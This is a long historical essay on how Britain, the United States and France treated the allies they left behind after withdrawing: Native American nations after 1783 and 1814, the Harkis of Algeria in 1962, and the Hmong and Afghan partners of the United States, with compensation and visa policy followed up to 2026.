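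Some allies doubted that Britain would stand by them. A missionary recorded a speech, supposedly from 1781, in which the Delaware chief Captain Pipe told the British that they might soon make peace with the Americans. He compared himself to a dog set on its quarry, and suspected that if he looked back he would see the hunter shaking hands with the enemy.

### The treaty that left them out

The western Native nations were still holding off American forces when the fighting stopped, and had routed them twice in 1782. Calloway (1995), in *The American Revolution in Indian country*, argues that the peace was a greater disaster for them than the war. In the 1783 treaty, Britain transferred all the land between the Great Lakes, the Mississippi and Florida to the United States, without mentioning the Native people who lived there.

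Haldimand learned the terms in April 1783 and tried to keep them secret. He wrote to a fellow general, "I am heartily ashamed, and wish I was in the interior of Tartary" (Shepherd 2024, *Thunderstruck*). Arent De Peyster, the commander at Detroit, had official notice of the treaty by early May. In late June a chief from the Wabash River told him that by helping the British "it seems we have wrought our own ruin", and De Peyster replied that the war had saved the chief's lands.

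Native leaders objected that the king had given away something he had never owned. Alexander McGillivray, a Creek leader, wrote that his people had done nothing to give the king the right to dispose of their country, unless shedding their blood for him counted. The treaty's wording gave them some support, since the king gives up only his own claims to "government, propriety and territorial rights" in the text on GovInfo, the US government's document archive. Alexander McKee, a British official whom the western nations respected, made a similar argument in September 1783, when he told delegates from more than a dozen nations that the new boundary did not take away their right to the soil. On this reading, the Americans had gained only the right to buy land from its owners.

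The delegates seemed satisfied, but McKee could not make the Americans agree with him. In October 1784, at Fort Stanwix in New York, American commissioners told the Six Nations, "you are a subdued people", and demanded land by right of conquest. They made similar demands of other nations in 1785 and 1786. Lord Shelburne, the prime minister who had negotiated the peace, denied that Britain had abandoned its allies, saying it had "remitted" them to the care of neighbours who had every interest in being their friends.

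### The Grand River grant

Haldimand did more for the allies than the treaty had, partly because he was ashamed and partly because he was afraid of them. He had warned London in 1782 that if the western nations merely stayed neutral, his troops could not hold Detroit against a determined attack. Calloway writes that after the peace, British officers feared their former allies would turn on them.

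Haldimand acted quickly. By 26 May 1783, according to letters published by the Niagara-on-the-Lake Museum, he had agreed with Brant to look for land north of Lake Ontario and was sending his surveyor general to inspect it with a party of Mohawks. A year later he bought a large area from the Mississaugas, another Native people, for £1,180, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Haldimand Proclamation*. On 25 October 1784 he granted the Six Nations about 950,000 acres, covering six miles on each side of the Grand River from Lake Erie to the river's source, "which them and their posterity are to enjoy for ever".

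The grant was generous, but the two sides disagreed from the start about what the Six Nations could do with it. The Crown thought they could lease or sell land only to the Crown. Brant thought they could deal with anyone, and in the 1790s he arranged sales of about 350,000 acres to provide an income for his people. In 1793 the Crown issued a new patent for the grant, which the Six Nations Council says covered only about 675,000 acres because it left out the land around the head of the river. Settlers moved in without permission, and officials took further surrenders of land in the nineteenth century. According to CUNY New Media Lab's *Purported Surrenders of Lands in the Haldimand Tract*, the reserve now has about 45,000 acres, less than 5% of the original grant.

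The Six Nations' elected council sued Canada and Ontario in 1995, and the trial opened in Toronto in October 2026. MBC Radio's *Up to $8.7 trillion at stake as Six Nations land claim* (2026) reports that the council is asking for money, not the return of land. The council alleges that officials "carelessly and in some cases corruptly" sold or expropriated the land and spent the proceeds on projects such as the Welland Canal. The federal government says the Six Nations lost the land through valid surrenders and sales. Both governments deny that Haldimand's proclamation was a treaty, and say Canada isn't liable for misconduct before it became a country in 1867.

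A federal document puts the possible compensation between 13.9 billion and 8.7 trillion Canadian dollars. The court has set aside 350 days, ending in December 2027, but the government has warned that the case could last more than a decade if it reaches the Supreme Court. In November 2026 the court was still hearing witnesses for the Six Nations. One of them, Joseph Martin, said his people had lost their homeland "by teaming up with the Crown" (Latkowski, 2026, *Six Nations Elected Council land rights trial focuses on language*).

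The Six Nations people who moved to Canada received a large grant that later shrank. The nations further west, whose homes were now inside the United States, got no comparable grant.

### The closed gates of Fort Miamis

Britain had promised to hand over Detroit, Niagara and its other posts on the American side of the new border "with all convenient speed". It kept them for thirteen years, partly to protect its influence among nearby Native nations. Calloway notes that keeping them made Britain look ready to support Native resistance, although it was careful to avoid another war with the United States.

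A confederacy of western Native nations defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791, killing more than 600 soldiers in the second campaign. In February 1794 Lord Dorchester, the governor general of Canada, told a Native delegation that he would not be surprised if Britain and the United States were at war within the year. That spring the British built a new post, Fort Miamis, on the Maumee River in what is now Ohio. The confederacy's leaders could reasonably expect the fort's garrison to help them.

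On 20 August an American army under Anthony Wayne defeated the confederacy's warriors at Fallen Timbers, a few miles from the fort. The survivors ran to the fort, but its commander, Major William Campbell, kept the gates shut. Wayne's men then burned the cornfields and storehouses around it, and the garrison did not fire.

Campbell had good reason to keep the warriors out, because letting them in could have started a war with the United States while Britain was already fighting France. British ministers were also negotiating with an American envoy in London, and in a treaty that November Britain agreed to leave the western posts by June 1796. The confederacy had lost only a few dozen men at Fallen Timbers, but it could no longer count on British help. In 1795 its leaders signed the Treaty of Greenville, which gave up most of present-day Ohio.

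### Tecumseh and the promise made at Ghent

Tecumseh, a Shawnee warrior, fought at Fallen Timbers. He later tried to unite the western nations, arguing that no single nation could sell land because it belonged to all of them. In 1809 American officials bought about three million acres from a few compliant chiefs, and in 1811 an American army burned the town where his followers had gathered. When the United States declared war on Britain in 1812, Tecumseh joined the British. He knew how the British had treated their allies before, but no other power could supply him with guns.

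Britain needed Tecumseh too, because it had few soldiers to spare for Canada. In August 1812 his warriors helped General Isaac Brock capture Detroit. But the Americans won control of Lake Erie in September 1813, and the new British commander, Henry Procter, decided to retreat. Tecumseh publicly reminded him that the British had made peace in 1783 without telling their allies, and had shut the gates of a British fort on them in 1794. He persuaded Procter to make a stand on the River Thames on 5 October. The British line broke within minutes, and Tecumseh died fighting.

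Peace talks opened at Ghent, in present-day Belgium, in August 1814. The British negotiators said there could be no peace without a permanent Native territory between Canada and the United States, roughly along the line drawn at Greenville. Neither country would be able to buy land inside it. This would have honoured what British officers had told their allies and given Canada a buffer. The Americans refused, saying that about 100,000 of their citizens already lived there. After two decades of war with France, the British cabinet did not want to keep fighting over this demand. By October it had settled for a promise to restore the allies' rights.

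This promise became Article IX. In the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, the United States agrees to end hostilities with any Native nation it is still fighting when the treaty is ratified. It must also restore "all the possessions, rights, and privileges" that the nation had, or was entitled to, in 1811.

The National Park Service's *War's End* says that the American government largely ignored this article and that Britain showed little interest in enforcing it. The first claim is slightly too harsh, because in September 1815, at Spring Wells near Detroit, the United States signed a treaty with several western nations that restored the rights they had held in 1811, in almost the same words as the article.

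But those rights weren't worth much. By 1811 the western nations had already given up land, in 1795 and 1809, and Article IX did not return it. The article also left out the ban on land purchases that the British had initially demanded. In 1817 American officials bought most of the remaining Native land in north-western Ohio.

Article IX also had no means of enforcement. The negotiators had taken much more care over the border with Canada. The treaty provided for two commissioners to decide who owned some islands in Passamaquoddy Bay, on the Atlantic coast, and for a friendly ruler to decide if they disagreed. A Native nation that thought the United States had broken Article IX could only ask Britain to complain. Britain had already withdrawn its soldiers, and would probably have had to threaten a third war to make the United States do much in response.

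### Allies of the winning side

Native nations that had backed the United States also lost land. The Oneidas, one of the Six Nations, had fought on the American side in the Revolution. An American general, Philip Schuyler, told them that "sooner should a fond mother forget her only son than we shall forget you". Congress guaranteed their territory in 1784, and the United States repeated the guarantee in 1789 and 1794. But New York State kept making treaties to acquire Oneida land, in violation of federal law, and by 1838 it had taken their entire homeland.

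The Creeks of Georgia and Alabama are an even clearer case, because the national government itself took their land. In 1813 a civil war among them drew in the United States. Many Creeks fought beside General Andrew Jackson and helped him crush the hostile faction, the Red Sticks, at Horseshoe Bend in March 1814. The next month General Thomas Pinckney sent word that the government would remember the friendly Creeks' loyalty and respect their claims when it took land to pay for the war.

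On 9 August 1814 Jackson and the Creek chiefs signed the *Treaty with the Creeks* at Fort Jackson in Alabama. Most surviving Red Stick leaders had fled to Florida, so nearly all the chiefs who signed were Jackson's allies. The preamble blames the war on "more than two-thirds" of the nation's chiefs and warriors, and acknowledges that the rest had been faithful to the United States. The treaty nevertheless took more than 20 million acres from the whole nation, about half of its land. A friendly chief or warrior whose home was in the ceded area could keep one square mile around it, but only while he or his descendants lived there.

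The allies' loyalty did not protect their land, partly because of where it was. The cession separated the Creeks from Spanish Florida, and another article of the treaty banned them from dealing with British or Spanish posts. Jackson wanted that border secure, and settlers wanted the land for cotton, whichever side its owners had taken. The friendly chiefs protested, but the treaty describes their nation as "reduced to extreme want", and they depended on American food until the next harvest.

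Article IX could not help the friendly Creeks, because it covered only nations still at war with the United States and they had fought on the American side. The Red Sticks in Florida had a better argument. Edward Nicolls, a British officer there, told them that the article entitled them to their land and took one of their leaders to London to make the case, but the British government would not support it. The United States held that the Creek war had ended with the Treaty of Fort Jackson. The president proclaimed that treaty on 16 February 1815, and an official copy of the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* shows that he ratified the Ghent treaty the next day.

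Britain's western allies and the friendly Creeks both lost most of their land, but for different reasons. Britain did not want its allies' land, but defending them had become too expensive, so it stopped, and the Americans took the land. A patron in that position may still compensate the people it leaves behind, as Haldimand did, if it has land to offer and some reason to fear them. The United States stayed, and it wanted the Creeks' land. Once the Red Sticks had lost, it no longer needed Creek soldiers enough to give up that land, and statistical work on its treaties with Native nations suggests that terms generally became harsher as it grew stronger.

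Joining the winning side therefore did not protect an ally whose land the winner wanted. The Oneidas backed the Americans in the Revolution and lost all their land in New York, while descendants of the Mohawks, who backed Britain, share a reserve on the Grand River. The Catawbas of the Carolinas did better by constantly reminding their neighbours that they had fought for American independence, but Calloway treats them as an exception.

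The United States had guaranteed the Creeks their remaining land in the Treaty of Fort Jackson. In the 1830s, when Jackson was president, it forced the Creeks, including men who had fought for him at Horseshoe Bend, to move west of the Mississippi.

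## What happened to the Harkis when France left Algeria?

In March 1962, France ended its war in Algeria with an agreement that did not mention the Algerian auxiliaries who had fought for the French, the best known of whom were the Harkis. Britain had similarly left its Native American allies out of the treaty of 1783. After the French withdrew, supporters of the new state killed many of the auxiliaries, probably tens of thousands. Others escaped to France, where many lived in camps for years.

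### Who the Harkis were and why they enlisted

Strictly speaking, a harki was an auxiliary whom the French army recruited in Algeria between 1955 and 1962 to fight the National Liberation Front (FLN), the main independence movement. Chemins de mémoire's *The harkis' Algerian War* lists four other categories of Algerian auxiliary, and many more Algerians were regular soldiers, police or civil servants. *Reprisal violence and the Harkis in French Algeria, 1962* (Evans, 2016) cites a newspaper's count of 263,000 Algerians in French service at the ceasefire, of whom only 58,000 were harkis. After independence people used the word for all of them, and in Algeria it came to mean "traitor".

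Regular soldiers had careers and pensions, but most harkis never signed a contract. *L'engagement des harkis (1954-1962)* (Hautreux, 2006) reports that they earned 750 francs a day, without the free housing, family allowances and social insurance that rural police guards received. The army lent them weapons only for operations.

The army had only 2,186 harkis in January 1957. It then recruited heavily, partly because it needed men who knew the country and partly to show the world that Algerian Muslims were fighting for France. The army's controller-general counted 153,000 auxiliaries at the end of the war, including about 60,000 harkis, but records that Hautreux used show only 41,383 harkis on 1 March 1962. The figures may differ because officers added up who had been present at the end of each month or quarter. Africanews' *Harkis commemorate 60 years after Evian agreement with Algeria*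 (2022) puts the number of recruits over the whole war at up to 200,000.

Some harkis identified with France. Others were pursuing local quarrels, since the first units grew out of feuds between clans and families. Bachaga Boualam, a landowner who became vice-president of the French National Assembly, raised about 1,500 men in his own district.

Poverty was a more common motive. By 1959 the war had put two million Algerians in resettlement camps, and recruiters knew that many people would enlist for food and wages. Evans describes a 29-year-old father of three who in 1956 joined what he thought was the local police and only gradually realised that he was fighting a war.

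The FLN also drove people to the French side by killing villagers it suspected of disloyalty. Mohammed Harbi, a historian who had belonged to the FLN, thought this partly explained the jump in recruitment in 1957. French officers also coerced people into serving. They captured Saïd Ferdi when he was 13 and threatened to torture his father unless he worked for them. After that he had to keep fighting, because the FLN would have executed him as a traitor. Many harkis tried to stay on good terms with both sides, and the researcher Michel Roux calculated that about 40% of all harkis helped the FLN in some way.

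### What France promised

French officials assured their recruits that France would never hand Algeria over to the FLN. But in 1958 an FLN commander, Colonel Amirouche, wrote to one harki leader, "Will France take you?" and answered, "She will well and truly abandon you." Harki morale fell after September 1959, when President Charles de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice that included independence. The army tried to reassure the men about their future jobs and their French citizenship.

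French and Algerian negotiators signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962, and a ceasefire began the next day. The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Tamazount et autres c. France* (2024) quotes the guarantees that mattered most to the auxiliaries. Nobody was to face punishment or discrimination for acts committed before the ceasefire, and nobody could force an Algerian to leave the country or prevent one from leaving. These guarantees covered the auxiliaries without naming them, but like the article about Native nations in the Treaty of Ghent, they offered little protection unless someone was willing to enforce them.

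A French decree of 20 March let the harkis join the regular army, go home with a discharge payment, or work for the army as civilians for six months while they decided. The armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, had told commanders to explain how hard it would be for a harki and his family to adapt to France. He added that the army could not refuse people who faced real threats.

Many men may never have heard of all three choices, since former harkis living in France rarely mention them. Hautreux thinks commanders often simply discharged their men. By 1 May, only 11,998 harkis remained. Of those who had left since the start of March, 80% had taken the discharge payment, 11% had signed the civilian contract and 6% had joined the army. An official report on the French government site Vie publique describes the people France left behind as disarmed.

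Some FLN members promised to forgive harkis who stayed, sometimes in return for their discharge money. In an FLN document dated 10 April, the writer recommended winning the harkis over for the time being and judging them after independence.

### The orders of May 1962

Harkis in danger could apply to move to France, and on 10 April a government commission recommended transferring them. But applicants had to complete paperwork in French, which few of them could read. Officials also rejected people they considered too old or otherwise unfit to settle in France.

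Some French officers stopped waiting and sent their men across the Mediterranean themselves. On 12 May the minister for Algerian affairs, Louis Joxe, announced that France would "in principle" send back any auxiliaries who landed outside the official plan. Messmer confirmed the order the same day. The official convoys of early June took few families, and the government suspended them from 19 July to 19 September.

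Officers set up secret networks to get harkis out of Algeria, and Evans writes that large numbers reached France this way. Many officers felt they had given these men their word. General Maurice Challe had raised new harki units for his 1959 offensive. In April 1961 he joined a failed coup against de Gaulle, partly because he thought negotiating with the FLN betrayed the harkis. The coup probably made ministers more suspicious of any officer who acted on the harkis' behalf.

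### The killings

Reprisals began in March, but the presence of French troops seems to have prevented most large massacres until Algeria became independent on 5 July. The FLN's leaders then fought one another for power, and for about three months no one controlled the whole country. Local fighters rounded up former auxiliaries and often tortured and humiliated them in public before killing them. Some of these fighters had joined the cause only after the ceasefire and were trying to make up for joining late.

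Treatment varied widely from place to place. The killing eased in September, when Ahmed Ben Bella won the power struggle, and resumed in November, with the new army controlling it more closely. It had largely stopped by early 1963. The authorities also imprisoned thousands of former auxiliaries and made many of them clear minefields by hand along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders.

French soldiers were still in Algeria, and some massacres took place near their barracks. On 24 August their headquarters forbade officers to search villages for harkis or their families. The army could take in only people who reached a French post on their own, and it screened them when they arrived.

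### Why do estimates of the deaths vary so much?

The highest common estimate, 150,000, is extrapolated from one district. Jean-Marie Robert, the sub-prefect of Akbou in the mountains of Kabylia, reported 1,000 to 2,000 victims there. Algeria had 72 such districts, so harki groups multiplied his figures by 72 to get 72,000 to 144,000, and some rounded up to 150,000.

This calculation assumes that Akbou was typical, but the violence was very uneven. It also produces a death toll close to the number of auxiliaries in service at the ceasefire, even though tens of thousands of people escaped to France and many others survived in Algeria. Hautreux says the figure has no rational basis.

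The lowest commonly cited estimate of the deaths, 10,000, comes from the journalist Jean Lacouture, who published it in *Le Monde* in November 1962 using military sources. He counted only deaths between 19 March and 1 November, so he missed the second wave of killing. The French army had also admitted in August that it knew little about remote areas and that the FLN was hiding the deaths.

Other estimates fall between these two. A 1963 report gave 25,000, which France's Economic and Social Council later considered much too low. The historian Benjamin Stora has suggested 10,000 to 25,000, and Gilbert Meynier 30,000. In 2018 a government working group, which included members of harki associations, reported that historians were gradually agreeing on 60,000 to 80,000. That claim is hard to reconcile with Stora's and Meynier's estimates, or with the range of 15,000 to 30,000 on the education ministry's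 site Éduscol.

People also count different victims. In Akbou, a third of those executed were civilians rather than former auxiliaries. A Red Cross delegate estimated that 20,000 prisoners died clearing mines, which is twice Lacouture's total for all the killings. Nobody made a systematic count at the time, and the death toll has since become part of the harkis' campaign for recognition. A toll in the tens of thousands seems likely, but the evidence does not support a much more precise figure.

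### Did France abandon them deliberately?

President François Hollande said in 2012 that France had abandoned its own soldiers, and in 2016 he acknowledged that French governments were responsible for abandoning the Harkis and for the massacres of those left behind.

De Gaulle's words are the best evidence that this was deliberate. On 3 April 1962 he told his ministers that the harkis were "a magma which had served no purpose" and that France should get rid of them without delay. In 1959 he had said privately that France could not absorb ten million Muslims and remain a white, Christian and European country. He did not regard the harkis as French in the same way as the roughly one million European settlers who were leaving Algeria in 1962.

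Other accounts put more weight on confusion. In 2018 a legal adviser to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, argued that the government had misjudged the danger and that the military had made contradictory decisions during a chaotic withdrawal. In March 1962 one general estimated that only 700 to 800 heads of family in the Constantine region would consider leaving. *Le drame des harkis en 1962* (Ageron, 1994) also questioned the accusation of "cowardly abandonment".

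The government had strategic worries as well. De Gaulle thought that sending troops to protect the harkis might restart the war, and he wanted good relations with the new Algerian state. Officials also feared that the OAS, a terrorist organisation fighting to keep Algeria French, would hide its agents among the refugees.

The case that France deliberately abandoned the Harkis becomes much stronger over the summer. When Joxe and Messmer issued their orders in May, the large massacres had not started, and both men may have believed that the promise of no reprisals would be kept. Evans finds that by August the government could no longer deny the killings, but the official convoys did not resume until 19 September. Fear of another war may explain why French soldiers did not go into the villages, but it is a much weaker reason for stopping the convoys, because the Évian Accords allowed Algerians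 to leave.

### The camps

Hautreux estimates that 60,000 to 80,000 Algerian Muslims, including former officials and the auxiliaries' families, reached France after the accords. About 30,000 to 35,000 of them travelled through official channels. Africanews gives a total of about 90,000 between 1962 and 1965.

The government opened six camps from June 1962 to house arrivals temporarily and decide where to send them next. The army closed Rivesaltes, near the Spanish border, at the end of 1964. But Bias, in the south-west, became a long-term home for families. Its administrators imposed a 10 p.m. curfew, opened residents' letters and parcels, and charged them for a weekly shower. They also used families' welfare benefits to pay the camp's running costs. Younger children went to school inside the camp. In April 1963, inspectors found that nearly two million francs meant for the camp had disappeared.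 A doctor who started work there in the early 1970s thought everything about the place kept the men from getting jobs.

Young people at Bias and another camp, Saint-Maurice-l'Ardoise, rebelled in May 1975, and in August the government decided to close the camps. Many families stayed on, partly because they had lived apart from French society for so long.

### Compensation

In 1987, 25 years after independence, the French parliament granted 60,000 francs to each surviving auxiliary who lived in France and met its other conditions. It added 110,000 francs in 1994 and later an income for older veterans. These payments did little for people who had grown up in the camps. Abdelkader Tamazount, who was born in the Rivesaltes camp in 1963 and lived in the Bias camp until 1975, sued the state and won 15,000 euros in 2018.

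President Emmanuel Macron asked the harkis for forgiveness in September 2021. In February 2022, parliament passed a law acknowledging that France had abandoned them, but it offered compensation only for time spent in camps and similar places. Someone who had stayed for more than three months received 3,000 euros, plus 1,000 euros for each year. One man whose father had been arrested and tortured in Algeria called this "crumbs".

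Tamazount and three of his siblings took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in April 2024 that conditions at Bias had violated their rights and that France had paid them too little. The judges thought 4,000 euros was fair for each year at Bias. But they could consider only the period after France joined the European human rights convention in May 1974, so each sibling received less than 6,000 euros in additional compensation.

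A fifth applicant, Kaddour Mechalikh, sought compensation because France had left his family in Algeria. The FLN had shot his father, an auxiliary, in 1957, and Mechalikh said his family had suffered abuse and violence after independence. The Conseil d'État had refused to hear his claim because it concerned France's relations with another country, and the European judges accepted this. Survivors could therefore win compensation for bad conditions in camps in France, but not on the ground that the state was at fault for leaving them behind.

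In March 2025 France raised its payments to 4,000 euros a year for the camps at Bias and Saint-Maurice-l'Ardoise, but not for the other camps, according to the Algerian news site Echorouk Online. One woman's award then rose from 16,000 to 36,000 euros, and she continued to contest it before the Melun administrative court. In September the government added 37 more sites to the compensation scheme. By the middle of that month it had paid 22,542 of 32,569 applicants, according to an amendment in the National Assembly. The compensation commission thought the sites added in 2023 and 2025 might make another 20,000 people eligible.

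The government nevertheless proposed to spend 11.2 million euros less on these payments in 2026 than in 2025, and a member of the Assemblée nationale complained about the cut. The scheme is due to finish by 2027. Some families are still looking for their dead. Nacer (2026), in *Enfants harkis enterrés indignement*, reports that five families have filed a criminal complaint over children who died in a camp in southern France in the 1960s and whose bodies have disappeared.

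## What happened to the Hmong and Afghan partners of the United States after it withdrew?

In May 1975, American aircraft flew about 2,400 Hmong out of Laos and left thousands more near the runway. Both groups had belonged to, or depended on, an army that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had armed since 1961. The United States later took in well over 100,000 Hmong refugees. In August 2021, it evacuated far more people from Afghanistan than it had flown out of Laos, but by late 2026 it had almost stopped admitting the Afghan partners it had left behind.

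### The army in the mountains

Several hundred thousand Hmong lived in the mountains of northern Laos, and some had fought for France against the Vietnamese communists. By the end of 1960 the Lao communists, the Pathet Lao, were gaining ground with North Vietnamese help. The United States wanted to stop them without sending its own troops.

*Undercover Armies* (Ahern, 2006), the CIA's own history of the war, describes how the CIA officer Bill Lair met Vang Pao, a Hmong officer in the Lao army, in January 1961. Vang Pao told him that the Hmong could flee west or stay and fight, and that they wanted to stay. He said he had 10,000 men who could hold the mountains if someone armed them. On 24 January, cargo planes dropped weapons to the first 300 men.

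The Minnesota Historical Society's *Hmong Timeline* puts the army at more than 19,000 men in 1963 and nearly 40,000 in 1969. The Diplomat's *The CIA's 'Secret War'* (2011) says Vang Pao reportedly armed more than 60,000, a figure that may include everyone who ever served. Soldiers earned the equivalent of three dollars a month, and American planes dropped rice to their families, which made it hard to refuse to serve. According to Katrya Ly, families who would not give up their young sons lost food, aid and protection.

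At first the Hmong were defending their own territory. After American ground troops entered Vietnam in 1965, Washington increasingly valued them for keeping North Vietnamese soldiers busy in Laos. The Hmong guerrillas, who had relied on quick raids, began fighting much larger battles. In 1968 Edgar Buell, an American aid worker, said that 30% of a group of 300 recruits were 14 or younger and that the men between 16 and 45 were all dead.

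Hmong deaths in the war probably exceeded 10,000, but the evidence for three times as many is weak. The Minnesota Historical Society says that 30,000 to 40,000 Hmong soldiers died, and a veterans' group, SGU Veterans and Families of USA, gives about 35,000. But Ahern reports that Vang Pao put Hmong deaths at 11,000 in mid-1974. Vang Pao had recently asked the Americans for money to support 12,000 war widows, so he had little reason to choose a low number. The Historical Society also attributes 18,000 deaths to 1968 and 1969 alone, which is hard to reconcile with a report that the Hmong lost just over 1,000 men in the first five months of 1968.

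### What did the Americans promise?

Before he received any weapons, Vang Pao asked whether the United States would abandon the Hmong to their enemies, as France had in 1954. Stuart Methven, another CIA officer, assured him that the United States would honour any commitment for as long as the Hmong needed it. Methven could not imagine his country doing otherwise, but the Americans did not yet have the authority even to discuss military support.

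The best evidence for a promise of refuge is a letter by Jerry Daniels, a CIA officer who advised Vang Pao. Daniels wrote that he and "perhaps, other Americans" had told the Hmong that if they fought and lost, "we will take care of you". The word "perhaps" suggests that Daniels was not passing on a decision by his government, and no treaty or law required the US government to keep the promise.

Later recollections need some caution. Ahern (2017), reviewing Joshua Kurlantzick's *A Great Place to Have a War*, complains that Kurlantzick accepted doubtful stories from both Hmong and American veterans. Ahern served with Vang Pao in 1961 and had reasons to defend the CIA, but he is hard on his colleagues in his own history. He found that most of them assumed American support would last as long as the Hmong needed it, more out of affection for a brave partner than from studying how their country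 treated its allies.

Lair was one of the few who worried that the United States would tire of the war. He thought a smaller, more defensive force would have a better chance of surviving without American aircraft.

### Six days in May

A ceasefire in February 1973 ended most of the fighting in Laos. CIA officers turned to helping the Hmong raise chickens and plant coffee, and Vang Pao had to discharge soldiers. Saigon fell on 30 April 1975, and the communists closed in on Vang Pao's base at Long Tieng.

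On 9 May Vang Pao asked for planes to take his main officers and tribal leaders to Thailand. The State Department acknowledged an obligation to a "certain number" of Hmong, but it wanted to keep that number in the hundreds and make the flights look as if Vang Pao had chartered them privately. The department hoped to stay on correct terms with the coalition government in Laos and was already struggling with refugees from Vietnam and Cambodia. Vang Pao insisted on at least 300 families, or about 2,000 people.

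CIA headquarters pressed for bigger aircraft, but its priority was getting Vang Pao out, "even if some other Meo have to stay behind" (Meo was the outsiders' name for the Hmong). By 12 May only about 150 people had reached Thailand, and the two transport planes needed repairs. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then approved a larger military transport, which carried 425 people in two trips.

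Vang Pao left on the morning of 14 May, and the CIA cancelled the remaining flights. Many of his senior men had left on earlier planes, according to History News Network's *It's been 40 years since the Hmong fled Laos*. Ahern says 14,000 people remained at Long Tieng, while the Minnesota Historical Society says as many as 30,000 had crowded into the base. Depending on which figure is right, between one in seven and one in thirteen got a seat.

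### The forest and the camps

The new communist government tried to capture or kill Hmong who had worked with the CIA, and it imprisoned many of them. Some Hmong went into the forest and formed armed groups such as the Chao Fa. Ahern thought that one wartime stronghold, Bouam Long, was still holding out well into the 1990s. PRI (2011), an American radio network, reported that about 5,000 veterans and their descendants were still hiding in the mountains, under attack from Lao and Vietnamese forces. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many died after 1975.

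Tens of thousands of others crossed into Thailand, which did not want them. At first, the United States did not want them either. Theodore Shackley, who ran the CIA's East Asia Division, wanted even Vang Pao and the 2,400 evacuees to settle in Thailand. The director of the CIA gave Vang Pao a medal in December 1975. By late July of that year, about 30,000 refugees were living in three areas along the border, and 50 people had died at the main camp, mostly children with influenza or malaria.

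American policy had begun to change in August, when the president formally recognised that many of the refugees would never find homes in Thailand. The head of the immigration service objected, calling most Hmong "culturally unadaptable", but his agency eventually gave way. About 35,000 Hmong had reached the United States by mid-1980, and larger numbers followed after Congress passed a new refugee law that year. The last temporary shelter in Thailand, a monastery that had housed 15,000 Hmong, closed in 2004.

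### What the veterans received later

Between 130,000 and 150,000 Hmong refugees had entered the United States by 2000, according to the House Judiciary Committee's (2000) report on the *Hmong Veterans' Naturalization Act of 2000*. Many could not become citizens because they could not pass the English test. Their language had no written form until recent decades, and some had become soldiers between the ages of 12 and 14 instead of going to school.

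Congress passed the act in May 2000. It excused veterans and their spouses from the English test, made the civics test easier, and limited these benefits to 45,000 people. Applicants had 18 months to apply, and Congress later extended the deadline into 2003, according to AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. Officials had worried about fraud because the secret war left few service records, so the act let veterans submit sworn statements from their former commanders or comrades. Ahern notes that the CIA later regretted not giving some of its soldiers simple certificates of service when it discharged them.

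By 2000 the Hmong had voters and influential supporters. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President Clinton (2000) thanked two sponsors of the law, both of whom represented Minnesota, which had one of the largest Hmong communities. The American Legion and an association of Special Forces veterans also backed it. Shackley, who had wanted to keep the refugees in Thailand, gave Congress a statement in 1997 praising what the Hmong had done for American forces. Congress's budget office expected the law to cost less than $500,000 a year, so legislators could reward the veterans without taking much from anyone else.

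In 2011 the US Army refused to let Vang Pao be buried at Arlington National Cemetery. In 2018 Congress gave veterans of the secret war the right to be buried in other national cemeteries. They still do not receive the same benefits as American veterans, and veterans' groups continue to campaign for those benefits. FOX 9's *Hmong SGU veterans still fighting* reports that the veterans were still seeking recognition 50 years after the war.

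In an official history, Ahern agreed with a CIA manager who had concluded, more than a year before the ceasefire, that the Hmong would have been less badly off if they had never joined the Americans. But refusing to join would hardly have been safe. In 1961, Vang Pao believed that his people would have to flee if they did not fight.

### Deportations to Laos

Resettlement did not make every Hmong family secure. In 2025 the United States deported Ma Yang, a Milwaukee mother of five, to Laos. A personal blog, *Wednesday, May 14, 1975. Hmong evacuation* (2025), says she had lived in the United States since she was eight months old and spoke only English. She had lost her right to live there after pleading guilty in a marijuana case.

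In May 2026 the government deported Zong Yang, a father of five from South St. Paul, Minnesota, during a large immigration operation in the state. *A new morning* (Vue, 2026) describes how his wife is now raising their sons alone. These cases do not establish how many Hmong residents the government has deported, but they show the limits of the law of 2000. Only citizenship fully protects a resident from deportation, and the law helped veterans and their spouses become citizens but did nothing for grown children like Ma Yang.

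### A visa for service in Afghanistan

Unlike the Hmong, Afghans who worked for the Americans had a promise written into law. In 2009 Congress created a special immigrant visa for interpreters and other Afghan employees. Applicants had to prove their service and show that it had put them in serious danger. Those who received the visa became permanent residents when they arrived in the United States. But applications often took years, and many people were still waiting when the Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021.

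American troops held the airport for another two weeks. The airlift took out about 124,000 people, including Americans and other foreigners. More than 70,000 Afghans then came to the United States, many of whom had never worked for the Americans. Getting on a plane depended partly on luck and connections, and most of the visa applicants were probably still in Afghanistan when the last flight left.

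The Taliban announced an amnesty, but the United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by the end of June 2023. Most of the victims had served the Afghan government, so the figure is weak evidence of the danger to Afghans who had worked for the United States. It is far below even the lowest estimates for Algeria in 1962, though the mission could count only the cases it documented.

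### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

President Trump suspended refugee admissions on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June he banned most Afghans from entering the United States, but made an exception for holders of the special visa. His administration also ended the temporary protection that had allowed some Afghans to stay.

In November 2025 a shooting in Washington killed one National Guard soldier and badly wounded another, and police arrested an Afghan who had served in a CIA-backed unit. The government then paused applications from Afghans already in the country and removed the exception for special visas from January 2026. Marcellus and Karaghool (2026) write in *We both swore the same oath. Afghan allies are still waiting* that the government has since almost stopped issuing these visas. They argue that officials should judge each applicant on the evidence instead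 of excluding a whole nationality.

More than 175,000 Afghans already have approvals for special visas, according to a report by the nonprofit #AfghanEvac described in *Hundreds of thousands of Afghans shut out of US resettlement* (Dyer, 2026). Over 1,000 others are living on a former American base in Qatar. In September 2026 the administration agreed to keep the base open for nine more months (Tubman, 2026, *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve*). Even some Afghans who have settled in the United States fear losing their permanent residence (Bustillo, 2026, *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan*).

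### Why did more people get out in 2021?

The United States was capable of a rescue on the scale of Kabul in 1975, but did not attempt one for the Hmong. Nearly 140,000 people evacuated from Vietnam entered the United States that year, according to the military news site MilitarySpot. The Kabul evacuation in 2021 therefore does not show that the United States had learned to look after its allies.

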